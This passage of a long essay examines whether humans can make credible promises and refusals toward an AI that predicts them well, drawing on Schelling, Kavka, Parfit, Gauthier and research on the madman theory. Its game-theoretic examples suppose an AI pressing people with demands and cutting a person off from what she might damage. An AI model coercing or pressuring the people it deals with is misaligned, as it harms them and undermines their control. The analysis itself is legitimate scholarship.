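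In one of Schelling's examples, two people are in a boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, he will not believe her. But he has reason to row if she starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over. Schelling also imagines a roulette wheel that spins once a day and sets off a war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner tells the enemy the odds and shows that she cannot stop the wheel until the enemy complies. At 1 per cent a day, the chance of war within thirty days is 26 per cent. The daily chance has to be small because the danger begins before the enemy has had time to act.

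Threatening to take a risk of disaster can work even against an AI that predicts people very well. People will often take a small risk of a disaster that they would never cause on purpose. The AI may foresee both, so a threat to take the risk can be credible even when a threat to cause the disaster would be a bluff. Once someone has taken the risk, knowing their character does not tell the AI whether the disaster will happen, and the drawback is that it sometimes will.

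Schelling thought it could make sense to keep an enemy guessing, as long as the enemy was not guessing about one's motives. Pauly and McDermott, writing about nuclear brinkmanship, argue that chance can play a part even if a leader does not lose control, because emotion might lead her to carry out an irrational threat. That may be true between humans, but an AI that could foresee how she would react under stress would remove that kind of chance, though not the kind a roulette wheel produces.

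### Predicting only the odds

In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study a predictor that can learn the probability of each action but not which action will be chosen. In their example, a robot plays rock, paper, scissors at random. Someone who can foresee its next move wins every time, but knowing only that each move has a one-in-three chance gives no advantage.

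When a human might refuse, the AI only needs to know how likely that is, but promises are harder. In the paper's version of the Trust Game, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob. His robot either cooperates, which earns each of them $20,000, or defects and keeps her money. She can pay $2,000 to learn how likely the robot is to cooperate. Bob, like Bobble earlier, stands in for a human making a promise to an AI.

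Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates, then notices that Alice would still lend to one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time. If the robot cooperates with probability q, lending earns Alice an average of 20q − 100(1 − q) thousand dollars, which is positive when q is above 83.3 per cent. At 85 per cent, she would earn just enough to cover the $2,000 she pays to look at the robot. But she has already spent that money when she decides whether to lend, so Bob can lower q to 83.3 per cent. Lending then earns her nothing on average, so paying to look leaves her $2,000 worse off.

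Alice can work this out beforehand, so she doesn't look. Without looking, she has no protection against a robot that always defects, so she doesn't lend either. This leaves both of them where they would be without prediction. In the original version of simulation, both could gain because Alice could learn what the robot was actually going to do.

People rarely choose exactly how reliable to be, but the temptation to be only as reliable as necessary is familiar. Someone who knows that a lender will tolerate an occasional missed payment may start to miss one now and then.

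Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where the predicted player sees the other's move before responding, paying to learn the odds can't produce a new equilibrium that is better for both sides. Many promises have this structure, including the one Schelling's prisoner would like to make, since the kidnapper must release him before he decides whether to keep quiet. An AI that could learn the odds at no cost would have less of a problem. In Alice's place, it could check the odds every time and lend to a robot that cooperates 84 per cent of the time. But it would earn only about $800 on average, while Bob would make almost $33,000.

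Learning the odds is more useful to Alice if she can also trust Bob partly. Suppose that under partial trust each of them earns $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and the robot can steal only $25,000 if it defects. The robot cannot tell whether she has chosen partial or full trust. If it cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time, Alice does better with partial trust, and Bob loses most of his profit. He therefore has a reason to keep the rate from falling below that level, which leaves Alice with a gain.

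There is now an equilibrium in which Bob sends the 88 per cent robot 92 per cent of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8 per cent. Alice pays to look about three times in ten and otherwise trusts him partly without looking. She averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,000. An AI dealing with a person could do something similar by limiting how much it stakes on the person's promise, as long as the person doesn't know how much is at stake when deciding whether to keep it.

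The same paper finds that learning the odds can also help when two parties must agree on a joint project before the question of trust arises. If one sometimes holds out for the project he prefers, the other can learn this in time and go along with it, rather than end up with no project.

Sometimes both sides do better if the predictor can learn only the odds. The two business partners with the four-letter password could not work together if he could foresee her password and steal the profits. If a machine picks the password at random and he learns only the odds, he can check how likely she is to cheat him but still has to guess the password. She loses that protection if she makes up the password herself and he can predict the sort of word she would choose.

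## Can a person make themselves do what they will later have reason not to do?

A good predictor rewards people who will carry out a commitment even after it has stopped being in their interest. It would be useful to be such a person, but the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle in which deciding to become one doesn't seem to be enough.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check whether you have the intention, and if you do, he will pay you tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and once you have it you are free to change your mind.

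You can't get the million by planning to collect it and then pour the toxin away, because if that is your plan at midnight, you don't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect this. Drinking the toxin would still be worth it for the million. But by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking won't change that. You will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. You know all this tonight, so it is hard to see how you can intend to drink.

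The contract rules out the usual ways of making yourself drink. You may not hire a hitman to kill you if you fail to drink, or sign a legal agreement to give all your money to a political party you dislike in that case. You also may not hire a hypnotist or arrange to forget the awkward facts. As midnight approaches, you can only keep telling yourself that you will drink.

Kavka thinks intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than commands you could simply give yourself at midnight. The million is a reason to intend to drink, but not to drink. He compares intentions to beliefs, which people can't choose at will because evidence constrains them. Reasons for acting constrain intentions in the same way.

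The paper *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* distinguishes being unable to form an intention at all from being unable to form it rationally. Something like hypnosis might still produce an intention that a person can't form rationally. The distinction matters for someone who wants to deter an AI, because a refusal that the AI foresees will deter it whether or not refusing would be rational.

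### A judge who reads the act

Kavka's scanner detects what a person intends at midnight, whereas a predictive AI forecasts what they will do the next afternoon. Suppose the billionaire replaces the scanner with a perfect predictor and pays only those who will drink the toxin.

| Person | Intends to drink at midnight? | Drinks? | Paid under the scanner? | Paid under the predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
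| Makes a resolution and keeps it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Makes a resolution and drops it in the morning | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Only pretends to intend it | No | No | No | No |
| Doesn't intend it, but drinks the next day on a dare | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Under the scanner, you do best if you sincerely resolve to drink and drop the resolution in the morning, because you get a million dollars and stay well. Self-deception would therefore work, if the contract allowed it. You might convince yourself tonight that you have to drink to get the money, then notice the mistake over breakfast. But the predictor would foresee that you will notice. A false belief earns you the money only if it lasts until the afternoon and makes you drink, in which case you still get ill.

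In one respect the predictor's test is easier to pass than the scanner's. You don't have to form any intention tonight, as long as something will make you drink tomorrow, such as stubbornness or a dare. The question is then whether people can arrange to be moved in this way without the bets and contracts that the billionaire forbids.

### Corrupting oneself on purpose

Kavka had already looked at how someone might do this, in a paper about nuclear weapons. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because its rival would likely learn of a bluff through leaks or spies. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might cause human extinction. The nation knows it would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

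Kavka draws three paradoxes from this. It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, because the intention prevents a catastrophe and, if it works, nobody has to act on it. A rational and good person, however, can't form that intention. If they don't treat the moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive, they aren't good, and if they do but are disposed to retaliate anyway, they aren't rational. So such a person may have a duty to corrupt themselves. A vengeful person can form the intention, and it might even be wrong for them to reform.

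Making a pledge won't change a good person's values, so they would have to start a process that does, such as a programme of re-education. Kavka compares them to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up the habits of hard-working classmates. Schelling and others had discussed handing retaliation over to a vengeful agent or an automatic machine. Kavka adds the option of handing it to the defender's own future self, altered to be willing to retaliate.

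Kavka expected such situations to be rare, since bluffing is usually a promising alternative. His exceptions include a defender who lies badly and an opponent who is shrewd and knows the defender well. An AI that predicts people better than they predict themselves is an extreme case of that opponent, so the situation he thought rare could become common. He also suggests that someone who tries to corrupt themselves can bluff in the meantime and keep bluffing if the attempt fails, but that would not work against such an AI.

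Kavka imagines three people in this position. One refuses to try, one tries and succeeds, and the third tries sincerely but is too good a person to succeed. He thinks we are inclined to admire the third most, but a predictor would treat that person exactly like the first.

Refusing a demand is usually less morally troubling than nuclear retaliation, unless other people would suffer for it. But both pose the same practical difficulty, because the person has to become someone who gives a certain reason less weight than they now think it deserves.

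### Parfit's hitchhiker

Promises raise the same problem in a more familiar form. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (Yudkowsky, 2016) retells a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studies facial expressions and is extremely good at spotting lies. He asks whether the traveller can honestly say they will withdraw $1,000 and pay him when they reach town. Both are selfish and perfectly rational. The traveller says yes, but knows they will have nothing to gain by paying once they are in town, so the answer is a lie. The driver sees this and leaves without them.

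The driver also asks whether the traveller has thought through what they will do in town, and whether they are trying to think one thing now while expecting to think another later. He asks these questions to detect people who have talked themselves into sincerity. He may still fail to detect a traveller who answers honestly and then changes their mind at the cash machine. A driver who could predict what the traveller will do would leave that person in the desert too.

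This matters even if the driver is sometimes wrong. If being someone who pays raises the chance of rescue by only one percentage point, it is worth $1,000 to anyone who values their life at more than $100,000.

Theories of rational choice differ on what the traveller should do in town. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. Nothing the traveller does in town can put them back in the desert, so the theory favours keeping the money. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good the news of them would be. It also favours keeping the money, because the traveller already knows they were rescued and paying would give them no further evidence of it. According to Yudkowsky, followers of either theory die in the desert.

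He contrasts them with what he calls logical decision theories. Someone who follows one of these theories pays, reasoning that if their way of deciding led to "don't pay", the driver would have seen it and they would have died. In the "updateless" version, they work out which policy is best overall and don't revise it when they learn that they are already safe.

By the same reasoning, they would drink the toxin if a perfect predictor were judging whether they intended to. But this reasoning describes an ideal agent. A human may find the argument convincing while dying of thirst and much less convincing at the cash machine, and the driver needs to know what they will think when it is time to pay.

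### Is it rational to follow through?

The philosopher David Gauthier accepts that rational people can't intend to do what they expect to have no good reason to do, but he thinks they can have good reason to return a favour even when they no longer gain by it. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) describes two farmers whose crops ripen at different times and who would each do better if they harvested both farms together. The first farmer needs help next week, and his neighbour will give it only if he expects help in return. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has nothing to gain by returning the favour. If he always does what is best for him from that moment on, he won't help. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and can see this, so both harvest alone.

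Gauthier argues that if the farmer wants his life to go as well as possible, a way of deliberating that makes it go worse must be flawed. He thinks we should judge a way of deliberating by all the effects of having it, including the assurances it lets us give. An action is then rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it, even when another action would be better at the time. On this view, the farmer should return the help, and you should drink the toxin.

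To make this less strange, Gauthier imagines that the billionaire would also accept your being tied to a couch all night, with a tube in your mouth and a timer that releases the toxin in the morning. Most people would think this worth a million dollars. If so, he argues, it must be rational to make up your mind to drink, which gets you the same money without the night on the couch. Someone who agrees about the couch can still reply that the straps stop you from backing out in the morning, which making up your mind does not do.

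He also considers a farmer who convinces himself, wrongly, that returning the help is rational, so that he can give a sincere assurance. The farmer can't arrange to believe this now and stop believing it after his own harvest. Even if he could, Gauthier says, the neighbour would presumably realise this and not help him. For the same reason, a predictor of the act would not pay someone whose self-deception will end before it is time to act.

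Gauthier's test for whether you should keep a commitment is whether, when the time comes, keeping it would leave you at least as well off as if you had never made it. A foolish promise fails this test, but an offer to pay $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 passes if it is worth at least $100 to you, because you end up no worse off than with no deal.

Most single threats fail this test. Suppose the two farmers share a lane and the neighbour stops helping to maintain it. The first farmer threatens to let the lane go to ruin, although he would rather maintain it alone than lose it. If the neighbour ignores him and he carries out the threat, he ends up worse off than if he had never made it. In earlier papers, Gauthier defended deterrence by arguing that if it was rational to make a threat, it was rational to carry it out. He now argues that a threat's failure shows that making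 it was a mistake. A farmer whose neighbour has helped him in return for a promise has no such reason to think that making the promise was a mistake.

The test gives different results in the two games discussed earlier. In the Commitment Game, a human who plays R gets 2, compared with 1 if she had never committed herself, so she should go through with it. In the demand game, she loses 16 if she stands firm after the AI has pressed, whereas without a vow she would have yielded and lost 4. Someone who follows Gauthier would therefore yield, and an AI that knew this would press. On Gauthier's view, then, a rational person can make the promise but not the vow to refuse, even though refusals looked easier to keep than promises when prediction was perfect.

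A policy can make it rational to carry out some threats and refusals. Gauthier compares carrying out a failed threat with never having had the policy behind it, and he allows that a policy of resisting threats may be rational. Suppose the AI would otherwise press the human repeatedly, and her policy of refusal has already deterred three demands. If the AI makes a fourth demand anyway and she refuses, she has lost 16 in total, the same as if she had yielded four times. If her policy had deterred more than three demands first, she would have lost less than by yielding each time. But Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the person who carried them out, because no number of earlier successes could make up for that. His argument therefore does not support a refusal that would ruin the person refusing.

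It also doesn't cover promises that might leave the person who makes them worse off. In one of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to a farmer and is otherwise worth nothing, an average of 6.4, while harvesting alone is worth 5. He would therefore promise to exchange help. But if he is unlucky, he will be worse off than if he had never promised, so he won't keep his word. The neighbour refuses because, given this risk, he expects 8 from helping and 9 from not helping. If the farmer could have bound himself whatever happened, the neighbour would have expected 10 from helping, and both could have expected to gain. Gauthier again suggests that a general policy of keeping such promises could help.

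Parfit thinks that Gauthier conflates two questions: whether it is rational to acquire a disposition, and whether it is rational to act on it. He argues that acquiring a disposition can be rational even when acting on it is not. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes two people on a desert island who can each tell what the other is disposed to do. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

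Gauthier once held that it would be rational for the man to refuse to hand over the coconut and die. He later said that people need not keep a disposition that has turned out to make their lives go worse. Parfit responds by supposing that the disposition had already saved the man's life, so it made his life go better on the whole, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Gauthier's revised view still implies that the man should let himself be killed over a coconut, which Parfit finds impossible to accept.

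He also doesn't think Gauthier's theory would be any truer if believing it were good for us. A demon might reward people for believing that an act is rational only if the person doing it is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie, and that belief would be useful but false.

Parfit is more persuasive about the coconut, but an AI deciding whether to pressure someone does not need to know which philosopher is right about the word "rational", because both agree that people can benefit from being disposed to ignore threats. The threat over the coconut was a mistake, since the man who made it could see that it would fail.

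The AI's decision depends on whether people who think it irrational to stand firm will do so anyway. Gauthier argues that rational people who think this can't even intend to stand firm. Parfit replies that there are exceptions, although they may require burdensome methods such as drugs or hypnosis. If they do, someone who agrees with Parfit will find it harder to deter an AI than someone who sincerely agrees with Gauthier, even if Parfit is right.

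### Plans and resolutions

Other philosophers start from the fact that people routinely carry out plans without reconsidering them. The boldest version of this approach is Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out even if something else has come to look better. She often ends up better off than someone who decides afresh at each step, and she doesn't have to pay for contracts or hitmen. Richard Holton's lecture handout *Strength of Will* (2009) gives the standard worry that such views leave too little for the person to do at the time of action, making her more like a machine locked into a plan. Being locked in is an advantage when dealing with a predictor, but McClennen's theory doesn't give her a way to lock herself in.

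In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Michael Bratman argues that it makes sense for people to resist reconsidering their intentions, because they have limited time and attention and need to coordinate. They often do this out of habit rather than by deciding not to reconsider.

As Holton explains, Bratman also proposes a test for when it is rational to stick to a resolution. At the end, you should be glad if you stuck to it and sorry if you didn't. A dieter who turns down a second dessert usually passes. Someone who drank the toxin would presumably fail, because they would be ill and would already have had the million dollars before they drank.

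Whether a person will be glad they refused a demand depends on what happens afterwards. Someone who panics and pays a blackmailer, then gets a second demand, will wish they had refused. But someone ruined by refusing, when one payment would have ended the matter, is unlikely to be glad they refused. Bratman's test therefore supports refusing when fear would lead a person to give in by mistake, but not when giving in really would be best once the demand has come.

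Holton doubts that regret is the right test. He describes a man, Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and vows undying commitment to whichever he is with. Everyone agrees that he should choose one woman and stay with her. But if he is contented by nature, he won't regret his choice whatever he does, and if he is discontented, he will regret it either way. It can be rational for him to persist even though he fails the test.

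In an annotated *Bibliography*, Holton summarises his argument that temptation changes people's beliefs as well as their desires. A dieter who wants cake, for example, also comes to think that one slice will do no harm. If she reconsiders whether to eat it, she will probably decide to, and by then that may seem best to her. It can be rational for her not to reconsider, and then her beliefs never change.

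Holton's 2004 article making this argument, *Rational Resolve*, is about people whose judgement will get worse. It helps someone who expects to be frightened or exhausted when the AI presses them. It is less help with the toxin, because you will be calm the next afternoon and have the same reasons for not drinking that you could see the night before. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) raises an objection that applies even when judgement will get worse. Holton takes a resolution to consist of an intention to act and a second intention that protects the first. The paper argues that if temptation can wear down the first intention, it can wear down the second just as easily.

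Knowing about a forecast may also weaken a resolution. Some studies have suggested that people become more likely to cheat after reading texts that argue for determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens. Holton suggests that these readers conclude that effort is futile. Keeping a resolution takes effort, so if he is right, a person who learns that an AI expects them to give in may stop trying and fulfill the forecast.

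The most recent of these treatments, Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences. She argues that rational people may be capable of this. If they are, outside bindings are needlessly roundabout, and only irrationally irresolute people need them. But those people may fail to arrange a binding, since a procrastinator can put that off too.

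One of Andreou's examples is a person saving for retirement. Each month they would rather leave the saving to their future selves, and a single contribution makes almost no difference, so they never build up a pension. She argues that we can't tell what someone is doing at a given moment by looking at that moment alone. If we judge both the policy and the action as wholes, or both as they unfold over time, we will not approve of one and condemn the other. This is a reply to people like Parfit, who endorse a disposition but reject the act that comes from it. It is more convincing for the pension than for the coconut, because missing one luxury is a small part of a good plan, while dying over a coconut ends the plan.

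### Giving oneself a reason

Another approach is to make sure there will be a reason to follow through. Kavka mentions in passing that a promise to yourself could win the million if you were one of those "strange people" who take pride in never breaking one, because you would then have something to lose by not drinking.

*Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) develops this thought using what the psychologist George Ainslie calls "private side bets". Roughly, people stake their trust in themselves, since they can expect to hold out in future only if they hold out now. Someone who breaks one vow therefore loses more than that vow was worth. In the demand game, that trust would have to be worth more than 12 to the person at the moment the AI presses.

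Resolve can produce the intended act even if it looks like a trick that people play on themselves. Holton points out in a handout that someone who avoids smoking in order to see themselves as a person who can avoid it really isn't smoking. The handout contrasts this with an experiment by Quattrone and Tversky in which people kept their hands in cold water for longer if they thought this was a sign of a strong heart, although enduring the cold doesn't strengthen the heart. If an AI is predicting only whether the person will smoke, abstaining counts as success whatever the motive.

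Philosophers disagree about whether a promise to oneself can make a person do what they later have reason not to do. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that it cannot, and that Gauthier's argument also fails. A private bet with oneself is weak too, because the person can cancel it for nothing, whereas Schelling's house seller would have to pay a third party to cancel the buyer's bet. An AI would therefore have to judge how much the person's pride will matter to them when the time comes to act.

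Emotions may be harder to cancel. In the late 1980s the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank argued that feelings such as anger and guilt can serve as commitments. An angry person may retaliate even at a loss, which makes the threat to retaliate believable. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason to keep a promise that nobody can enforce. A sense of honour can motivate both retaliation and promise-keeping. For these feelings to influence other people, those people must be able to tell them from pretence.

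Frank later tested this with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. They had strangers talk in groups of three for about half an hour. Each person then chose privately whether to cooperate with each of the others in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and predicted what the others would do. The predictions were better than chance, which is some evidence that character shows in a short conversation. But predictions can be better than chance and still fall short of the 80 per cent accuracy needed for resolute people to do better than bluffers in the demand game.

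An AI with years of someone's messages may be able to predict what they will do without seeing them blush, because it can look at what they did when they were angry or ashamed before, and how long the feeling lasted. Anger that would make a person refuse immediately may be gone by the next morning, so an AI that can choose when to press them can wait until it fades.

### Would anyone keep a promise to an alien?

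A recent forum post, *Honorable AI*, is more optimistic about what people can do. It proposes that humans look for an AI of roughly human intelligence that keeps its promises even in extreme situations, and offer it freedom and half the universe. In return, the AI would promise to stop all attempts to build artificial general intelligence for a thousand years and to leave the other half of the universe to humans. To argue that such minds can exist, the post reverses the roles and claims that some humans, though probably not most, would keep a promise like this to aliens.

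The argument rests on two traits. The first is never lying, which the post treats as fairly common and easy to adopt. The second is an ability to commit. If you could do something and want to be someone who will do it, you can become that person and can tell whether you have succeeded. When the aliens make their offer, a person with both traits must answer truthfully. They prefer the deal to no deal, so they become someone who will carry it out, say yes and keep their word.

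The requirement to know whether you have succeeded rules out sincere bluffers. But the second trait is the ability that Kavka thought rational people lack, and *Honorable AI*'s main evidence that some people have it is an impression that they do. The post says this trait is rarer and harder than honesty, especially if the commitment has to last through a great deal of learning and change. It also describes wanting to read a candidate's essays on problems like Parfit's hitchhiker before trusting the candidate, and expresses concern that so little philosophy should make so much difference.

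In the discussion that followed, the proposal's author could not name anyone he was more than 90 per cent sure would make the promise and keep it. He expected to need at least a year before he could honestly commit himself. He thought he would promise and follow through if he only had to press a button after that year, but that he should not promise if the task involved a lot of tedious work. His answer is more believable than a general claim to be resolute, because it depends on how hard the promise would be to keep.

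A critic replied that people might be right to break such a promise. If the aliens ate babies, a human who could trick them arguably should, and someone who became much wiser might rightly abandon earlier commitments. The critic also suggested that a mind would more naturally be honest only with those who can tell whether it is. An AI that predicts people well can tell, so a person would gain nothing by lying to it when making the promise. But they could still be tempted to break the promise once the AI had done its part.

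## Does it help to be, or to seem, irrational?

Someone who can't bring themselves to act against their own interest might still persuade others that they would. Cold War strategists took this possibility seriously because nuclear threats are hard to believe. Almost no sane leader would start a war that might destroy their own country, so a leader who seemed not entirely sane might gain more by threatening one.

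### The rationality of irrationality

Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture from March 1959, describes a game in which a victim resists or complies and a threatener then accepts the result or punishes it. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg lists four ways the threatener can make it plausible: bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. He can also actually be irrational, and Ellsberg's example is Hitler.

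Later that month Ellsberg gave another lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness". In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus describes it as the first and most complete statement of the idea. Ellsberg described two kinds of convincing madman. One is so unpredictable that he seems "at least 1% likely to do anything". The other is perfectly predictable but wants unusual things, and may not care at all what he would lose in a war.

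By Schelling's formula for how likely a threat has to be, a 1 per cent chance that it will be carried out deters only someone whose loss would be more than 99 times their gain. That may be true of nuclear war. In the demand game the AI's loss is only four times its gain, so a 1 per cent chance that the human would carry out a threat would not deter it.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling wrote that many attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities" in certain conflicts. Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist, gave this idea its usual name, the "rationality of irrationality". In *On Escalation* (1965), he compared international escalation to the game of Chicken. A skilful driver, he wrote, gets into the car visibly drunk, puts on dark glasses and throws the steering wheel out of the window at high speed. Kahn added that this driver has a problem if his opponent isn't watching,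 or is doing the same thing.

In Kahn's example, the driver's commitment comes mostly from having no steering wheel. Without one he can only go straight, whereas a drunk driver who still has a wheel might go straight or veer off the road. An article from the MIT Center for International Studies puts the drunk driver in the smaller of two cars, where he would come off worse in a crash. He can still force the other driver to swerve, but only if she thinks being drunk will make him keep going straight.

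The historian Jeffrey Kimball, writing for History News Network, found no sign that any of the strategists of the late 1950s recommended acting mad. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant his lecture as a warning about how America's enemies might behave.

Richard Nixon tried to seem irrational. He told his chief of staff about what he called his "Madman Theory", which was to let the North Vietnamese hear that he was obsessed with communism, couldn't be restrained when he was angry, and had his hand on the nuclear button. According to *The Madman Myth* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017), in 1969 Nixon sent 18 bombers carrying nuclear weapons towards the Soviet Union, where they circled near the border for several days. He also told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to shake his head and tell the Soviet ambassador that the president was out of control.

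Nixon had some success in seeming unbalanced. The ambassador reported home on his "growing emotionalism and lack of balance". But the Soviets either didn't understand what the bombers were for or thought they were a bluff, and they did not give him what he wanted.

### Four things people call madness

Nixon was pretending to be irrational. A leader who really can't weigh consequences is different, as is one who is merely unpredictable, whether by temperament or on purpose. Other people are sane about most things but will not give way on one point, whatever the consequences. An opponent might briefly confuse these types, but not all of them can threaten effectively.

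The economist Sandeep Baliga argues in Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?* (2017) that a threat deters only when the other side expects harm for defying it and no harm for complying. An employee whose boss pays him at random has no reason to work, and a country that expects a mad leader to attack whatever it does has no reason to obey him. A leader who punished defiance and was otherwise accommodating would do better, but Baliga says such a leader is "no longer mad".

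We can put numbers on this by changing the demand game slightly. So far, the human has done no damage unless the AI pressed her. Suppose that if the AI leaves her alone, she lashes out anyway with probability r, which costs it 16. If it presses, she stands firm with probability q, as before. Pressing then earns the AI 4 − 20q on average and holding back earns it −16r, so it holds back only if

q > 0.2 + 0.8r.

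If she never lashes out unprovoked, a chance of more than 20 per cent that she will refuse is enough to deter the AI, as before. If she lashes out unprovoked 40 per cent of the time, that chance must be above 52 per cent, so even a 50 per cent chance no longer protects her. If she is equally likely to cause the damage whatever the AI does, she can't deter it unless the damage is certain, because provoking her doesn't make the damage more likely and may gain the AI 4.

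She may also give the AI a reason to do something worse than press her. Suppose she refuses half the time and lashes out unprovoked 40 per cent of the time. The AI would lose 6 on average by pressing her and 6.4 by leaving her alone. If it can cut her off from whatever she might damage and lose only 5, it will do that instead.

Chance can still be part of a threat as long as complying ends the danger, as it does with Schelling's roulette wheel.

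McManus sorts leaders who seem mad by whether others think they have extreme preferences but still weigh consequences, or don't weigh consequences at all. She also asks whether this applies to particular issues or to everything. She expects extreme preferences on a single issue to help most, because the opponent believes the threat and can give in without expecting endless further demands. A leader who loses his temper only when provoked may also gain something, although opponents willing to run a risk will defy him. A leader who is extreme or erratic about everything does badly, because the opponent expects trouble even after giving in and may prefer to fight before the leader gets stronger.

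McManus illustrates this with four leaders as their adversaries saw them: Hitler over the Sudetenland in 1938, Khrushchev over Berlin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar al-Qaddafi. She chose the cases from her own knowledge of history and uses them to check whether the theory is plausible, not to prove it.

Hitler's opponents at first thought he was extreme only about uniting Germans in one country, and in 1938 they let him have the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. The following March he occupied Prague. His aims went further than they had seemed, and anyone who had predicted him correctly would have had far less reason to make the concession.

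### Do leaders with a reputation for madness get their way?

*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2019) was the first large statistical test. McManus measured each leader's reputation for madness from news reports and looked at what happened the following year. The figures below come from the correction she published after finding an error in how she had coded military strength (McManus 2020).

Her larger data set has 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders. For each, she recorded whether one leader started a militarised dispute with the other by threatening, displaying or using force. This happened in 0.7 per cent of cases. Leaders with a slight reputation for madness were 1.4 times as likely as others to become targets, and a strong reputation had a much larger effect.

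McManus still found the result for strong reputations when she ignored American news sources, left out English-speaking Western countries, or compared only leaders in similar circumstances. Reporters may call a leader mad because his country is already heading for conflict, which would exaggerate the effect. McManus reduces this problem by using the previous year's reputation and accounting for recent disputes, but she can't eliminate it.

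McManus's evidence on crises is thinner. It covers 759 disputes, and in 42 per cent of them the target answered with threats or force of its own. Targets were more likely to do so when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness, the opposite of what Nixon hoped for. But such leaders started fewer than 2 per cent of the disputes, or about 14, and the effect disappears when she averages reputations over five or ten years.

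A slight reputation for madness helped leaders whose country had less than about 40 per cent of the two sides' combined military strength. Their targets were less likely to fight back.

McManus suspects that a leader who seems mad fails because he can't credibly promise to leave others alone once they have given in. In the crisis data, a strong reputation for madness did more harm when the leader's country was more powerful, as one would expect if targets feared what he would do next. The larger data set doesn't show this pattern, so her explanation is plausible but not established.

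McManus also found that leaders with a strong reputation for madness were less likely than other leaders to fight back when someone else started a dispute with them. Some of these leaders, such as Saddam Hussein, faced several stronger countries at once, and the result is no longer clear when McManus counts each target only once per dispute. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the leaders who seem maddest are the ones who will refuse to give in.

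Sechser and Fuhrmann tested the related idea that countries with nuclear weapons can frighten others by creating a risk of accidental war. They compared more than 200 attempts at military coercion between 1918 and 2001, and found that nuclear-armed countries succeeded slightly less often than the rest. In the 19 crises they studied where one side used nuclear threats to extract concessions, leaders hardly ever expressed a fear of losing control. Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute this to the illusion of control, people's tendency to think they control events that depend on outside factors.

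### Survey experiments and recent leaders

Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, found clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier researchers had. In five survey experiments, he found that seeming mad gave a leader a limited advantage in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but did the leader significant political damage at home, which might cancel that advantage. An experimenter can change how mad a leader seems while keeping the dispute the same, which isn't possible with historical cases. But survey respondents risk nothing by standing up to a leader who seems mad.

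Political damage at home matters because a threat is less believable if the public might stop the leader from carrying it out. In *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics*, Lauren Sukin and Samuel Seitz (2026) argue that credibility depends on individual leaders and on public attitudes, especially in democracies.

The evidence on Donald Trump consists mostly of individual cases. He openly advertises the pose of irrationality that Nixon tried to pass off as real. According to Washington Monthly (2026), an interviewer asked him in October 2024 whether he would use force against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Trump said he wouldn't have to, because Xi Jinping respected him and knew he was crazy.

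In the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory*, James Boys credits this approach with the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA, new trade deals with Japan and South Korea, and higher defence spending by NATO allies. Schwartz's article on Trump's tariffs in Responsible Statecraft also notes that the European Union, Vietnam and Israel had offered to lower their trade barriers, but he expects opposition at home to limit what Trump can achieve.

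*It's a Mad World* (Zeitzoff, 2026) describes a case in which seeming irrational failed. In August 2026 Canada walked out of tariff talks with the United States, although this would probably hurt its economy. Trump had called for annexing Canada and made demands on everything from trucking to the status of the French language. McManus would predict Canada's response from a country that doesn't expect concessions to bring it peace.

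None of these cases shows what a calmer president would have got. Unlike nuclear threats, tariffs were something Trump could impose, and did, so the countries that gave way may have been responding to ordinary pressure from a large economy. Latham (2026) argues that volatility no longer works without clear objectives and visible limits, which would mean that the rational parts of the strategy are the useful ones.

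### Irrationality in front of a better predictor

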